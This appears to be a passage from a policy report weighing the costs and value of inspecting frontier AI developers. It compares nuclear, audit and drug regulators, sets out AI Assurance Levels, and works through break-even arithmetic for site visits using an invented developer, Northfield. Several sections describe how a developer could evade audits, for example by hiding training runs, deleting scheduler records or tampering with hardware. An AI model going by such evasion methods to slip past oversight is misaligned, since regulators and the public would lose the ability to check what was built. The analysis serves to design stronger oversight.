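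The PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors, has a 2026 budget of $362.1 million and expects to have 817 staff at the end of the year (the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). That is about $443,000 per employee. Accounting Today reported that the PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits in 2025. Its estimated spending that year works out to about $427,000 per audit, but the money also paid for setting standards and disciplining firms.

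The cost of an FDA inspection is harder to isolate because the fees factories pay also help fund the review of new generic drugs. In fiscal 2025, the agency charged each American factory making finished generic drugs about $232,000. Foreign factories paid $15,000 more because they cost more to inspect.

If the 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit each worked as many productive hours as NRC staff, the unit would have about 59,000 hours a year. Suppose a visit to Northfield took five officials eight weeks each, including preparation and writing up. That would use 1,600 hours, or less than 3% of the total, and would cost about $540,000 at the NRC's rate. But posting two permanent inspectors at each of ten developers would take half the unit. The AI Office could therefore make a few thorough visits a year with its current staff, but it would have to hire more people before it could copy the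 nuclear model.

The bill falls on different people in each case.

| Oversight | Who pays |
|---|---|
| NRC | Licence holders and applicants pay about $819 million in fees, and taxpayers cover most of the rest |
| PCAOB | Public companies pay $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million in 2026 |
| FDA | Drug companies, through fees, and taxpayers |
| AI Office | The EU budget |
| Illinois audits | The developer pays its auditor, and the state may charge it a share of administrative costs |
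| METR's team at Anthropic | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies offices, computers and access |

The PCAOB figures come from the SEC (2026). The NRC bills nuclear operators by the hour for inspections and recovers most of its remaining costs through a yearly fee, which is $5.554 million for each operating reactor. If an AI regulator billed by the hour, Northfield would pay more when its disorganised records took officials longer to check.

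### How much inspection is enough?

In March 2026 the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a smaller inspection programme. This and other changes cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports the reduction as from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are enough, but each plant will keep two resident inspectors.

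The NRC's staff justified the cuts partly by the industry's record. Over 25 years, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60%. Emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their rate in the programme's first five years. But some people inside the agency objected, and one told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

Such a record can't settle the argument by itself. Accidents may have become rarer because operators improved and need less inspection, or because inspectors caught problems early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December 2028. An increase in problems after the cuts would be some evidence that the lost inspection hours mattered.

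The PCAOB has had a similar debate. A former chair cited rising deficiency rates when asking for more money, and in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member cited falling rates as a reason for deeper cuts. AI regulators don't yet have a comparable record of deficiency rates.

### What a visit costs the developer

A visit also takes time from the developer's staff. If ten Northfield employees each spent ten days finding records and answering questions, and each person's day was worth €2,000, the visit would cost Northfield €200,000 in staff time.

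Delay could cost far more. Suppose the new model would earn €3 million a day and a visit delayed its release by five days. Northfield would receive €15 million later than planned. It would lose little if customers waited, but much more if they signed contracts with a competitor. Officials could avoid the delay by visiting after the release, but the public would already be exposed to any danger they found.

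Wider access also creates a security risk. If a visit added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a theft costing €10 billion, the expected loss would rise by €1 million. Secure access methods can reduce that risk, but nobody has good figures for it.

The most useful records aren't always the most dangerous to share. A thief could do little with the scheduler entry for Northfield's unreported run, but officials would learn more about the omission from that entry than from a copy of the model's weights. A regulator can therefore reduce the security risk by asking only for the access it needs to answer a particular question.

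### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The cost figures in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an API; a few internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
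| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs; computing records; staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, all relevant staff and safety communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
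| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

When the paper came out in January 2026, only AAL-1 was in use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and better protection for trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were uncertain. AAL-3 requires computing records that auditors can verify cryptographically, so that a developer can't easily hide a large training run. At AAL-4, auditors would also destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

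They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

An AAL-2 audit might well find Northfield's run with the larger budget, since auditors would see computing records and could look for cherry-picked results. But they would assume that Northfield was not actively deceiving them, so they might miss the run if Northfield had deleted the scheduler entry and told its staff to say nothing.

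METR's embedded team at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into one level. Its access resembles AAL-3 in some ways, but three subjects are off limits to the team, while an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system or decision. AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pay the auditor. METR meets that condition, but the Illinois auditors would not under the scheme lawmakers have described.

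The levels apply to a whole company as well as to a single model. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may approve a company's main product while a riskier internal version goes unchecked. Northfield's public chatbot, for example, could have excellent safeguards that do not control the version its engineers use. A company might also relax a safety filter after the audit.

### When a visit pays for itself

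In this invented example, 20 of every 100 model reports are deficient. A desk review catches 30% of the deficient reports, and a visit then catches 80% of those that the desk review missed. Neither check flags a sound report.

| Stage | Sound reports | Undetected deficient reports | Chance that a report with no finding against it is deficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 80 | 20 | 20% |
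| After a clean desk review | 80 | 14 | 14.9% |
| After a clean visit | 80 | 2.8 | 3.4% |

The desk review removes 6 of the 20 deficient reports. Of the 94 reports left that look clean, 14 are deficient, so a clean desk review still leaves about a 15% chance of a deficiency. Site visits find 11.2 of those 14, so the chance that a visit finds a deficiency is 11.2/94, or 11.9%.

If a visit costs €1 million, the regulator pays an average of €1 million/0.119, or about €8.4 million, for each deficiency it finds. The visit is worthwhile if finding one is worth more than that. In general, a visit pays if

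V > C/(p × d)

where

- V is the value of finding a deficiency;
- C is the cost of the visit;
- p is the chance that the report is deficient;
- d is the chance that a visit finds a deficiency if there is one.

The value of finding a deficiency is the hardest number to estimate. Many deficiencies are minor, such as a missing description of how the developer scored a test. But if one in 100 hid a danger that would cause €1 billion of harm, and finding it in time would prevent that harm, finding a deficiency would be worth €10 million on average, enough to justify the visit. If only one in 1,000 did, the value would fall to €1 million, which alone would not justify the visit.

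The calculation leaves out deficiencies that developers avoid because they expect a visit. Inspections of banks and workplaces can change behaviour, so this effect could add a lot to the value of a visit. But the €1 million also leaves out costs to the developer. If Northfield's staff time and the added risk of theft came to another €1.2 million, finding a deficiency would have to be worth at least €18.5 million to justify the visit.

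Officials are more likely to find a deficiency if they visit developers they have reason to suspect. If comparing documents raised the chance of a deficiency to 40%, the break-even value would fall to €3.1 million. For a developer with a 5% chance, it would rise to €25 million.

A cheaper check may be worth making before a visit. Suppose officials request raw records after a clean desk review, at a cost of €100,000, and catch half of the 14 remaining deficiencies. They would break even if finding a deficiency was worth €1.3 million. If the records showed no problems, the chance of a deficiency would fall to 8%, and a visit that caught 80% of what remained would be worth its cost only if finding a deficiency was worth more than €15.5 million. Requesting records first therefore makes a visit less worthwhile, unless the visit looks for something the records couldn't reveal.

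The frequency of releases also affects the cost. If Northfield released four models a year and each needed its own €1 million visit, the yearly bill would be €4 million. A permanent team might cost no more than that and would also see what happened between releases.

### When a developer can deceive both checks

The example depends heavily on the assumption that visits catch 80% of the deficient reports that pass a desk review. The deficiencies in these reports are likely to be harder to spot than average. Suppose visits instead caught 80% of all 20 deficient reports, including the 6 that a desk review catches. They would then find only 10 of the other 14, or 71%. After a clean visit, the chance of a deficiency would be 4.8%, and the break-even value would rise to €9.4 million.

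Deliberate deception could change the result much more. A developer that can write a misleading report may also be able to remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. In the next table, some of the 14 deficient reports come from developers that can always deceive both desk reviewers and on-site inspectors. Inspectors still catch 80% of the others.

| Share of the 14 that a visit can never catch | Deficiencies found | Chance of a deficiency after a clean visit | Break-even value of finding one |
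|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 3.4% | €8.4 million |
| A quarter | 8.4 | 6.5% | €11.2 million |
| Half | 5.6 | 9.5% | €16.8 million |
| Three quarters | 2.8 | 12.3% | €33.6 million |
| All | 0 | 14.9% | The visit never finds one |

The last row is extreme, but it shows why a regulator can't always multiply the failure rates of two checks. Doing so is right only if the second check is no more likely to miss a deficiency when the first has missed it. If both checks rely on the scheduler's records, for example, and Northfield has deleted the same entry from every copy, sending more officials to read them won't help.

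Officials would do better to add evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's bill or a report from an employee. This evidence can be valuable even if it isn't especially reliable overall, as long as it works when the other checks fail.

This also affects which developers officials should visit. A visit works best against honest mistakes and half-hearted concealment. A routine visit may achieve little against a developer determined to deceive officials, unless they have a tip or an independent record to follow up.

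### Transparency, audits or direct supervision?

Supporters of a transparency-first approach want developers to publish their frameworks and test results before governments impose detailed inspections. California's law mostly follows this approach, and Anthropic argued for something similar in 2025. Publication costs little and doesn't lock developers into testing methods that may soon be out of date. It also lets anyone look for problems, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Brundage and colleagues reply that transparency alone can't justify trust, because many important details are confidential and require expertise to interpret.

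Others want independent audits. One of the main advocates is Miles Brundage, the lead author of the assurance-level paper and a former policy researcher at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he has founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits but doesn't plan to carry them out. Brundage argues that AI companies shouldn't judge their own work. He thinks insurers, investors and business customers could demand audits even if governments don't. Illinois has chosen to require them by law. One of AVERI's donors is an AI insurer that has an interest in audits being adopted, because it writes standards that auditors could check companies against.

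Audits could draw on private expertise that governments find hard to hire, but there are few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred work full-time at organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety, and developers can offer these specialists very high salaries. If a law demanded deep audits before there were enough good auditors, weaker firms might carry them out. To make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit, Brundage and colleagues suggest exploring payment by insurers, by regulators or through an industry levy, but they don't recommend a particular model because the evidence is thin.

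Under direct supervision, government officials do the checking themselves. They don't compete for the developer's business, and the law can give them access to unredacted records and the power to impose fines. The AI Office already has some of these powers. The UK has built a sizeable team at its AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But the institute's testing role doesn't give it a general power to inspect developers. Officials' budgets also depend on politicians, and governments may be slower than private auditors to change their methods.

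A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring publication from every large developer, sending auditors to most of them each year, and using its own officials to recheck some audits and investigate suspected violations. Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors, with standards that the government approves.

### Burden and secrecy

Companies' main objection to audits and inspections is the burden. Brundage and colleagues accept that a small startup might abandon a product because it couldn't manage even a light audit, and that larger companies may find deeper audits too burdensome. SEC chair Paul Atkins has made a related argument about financial auditing, saying that regulators must benefit investors "without imposing excessive burdens on businesses". He says the PCAOB's support fee functions like a tax.

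The burden of an audit depends on the developer. The Illinois audit rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million audit would cost them less than 0.2% of their revenue. The same audit would cost a startup with $10 million in revenue 10%. A revenue threshold therefore addresses much of the objection about price, but not the one about delay, which may matter more to a large developer with close competitors. It also exempts small developers that may have dangerous models.

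Repeated checks by different governments could waste time without adding much assurance. Regulators could reduce this duplication by sharing findings, much as the FDA relies on some European inspections of drug factories. But if they all relied on one inspection, they would repeat its mistakes.

Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or carry ideas to competitors. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. That is a good answer for documents and test logs, but it is less convincing for model weights, because financial auditors don't normally need them and a company can't make them secret again once a thief has copied them. The risk of theft is a reason to limit access to weights, but not to refuse officials a list of test runs.

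### False comfort from a weak inspection

A weak inspection can be worse than none if people trust it too much. In the example above, suppose a rushed visit caught only 10% of the deficiencies that the desk review had missed. A clean result would lower the chance of a deficiency from 14.9% to 13.6%. If customers and officials thought the visit had been thorough, they might believe the chance was 3.4% and relax other precautions.

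Inspections may also weaken over time. Once Northfield knows that officials always check the same ten documents, it can perfect those ten and neglect everything else. Methods that worked on one generation of models may fail on the next.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its level of assurance, what it excluded and which assumptions it relies on. A conclusion would lapse when one of those assumptions stopped being true. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. These measures would help careful readers, but many people will see only a headline that the company passed.

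A regulator could limit the damage by publishing what its officials checked and found, rather than issuing a simple pass. After a short visit to Northfield, it could report that officials had read 52 transcripts, had found no unexplained scores and had not checked whether the list of runs was complete. Northfield could still advertise the result, but customers and journalists could see what had not been checked and ask about it.
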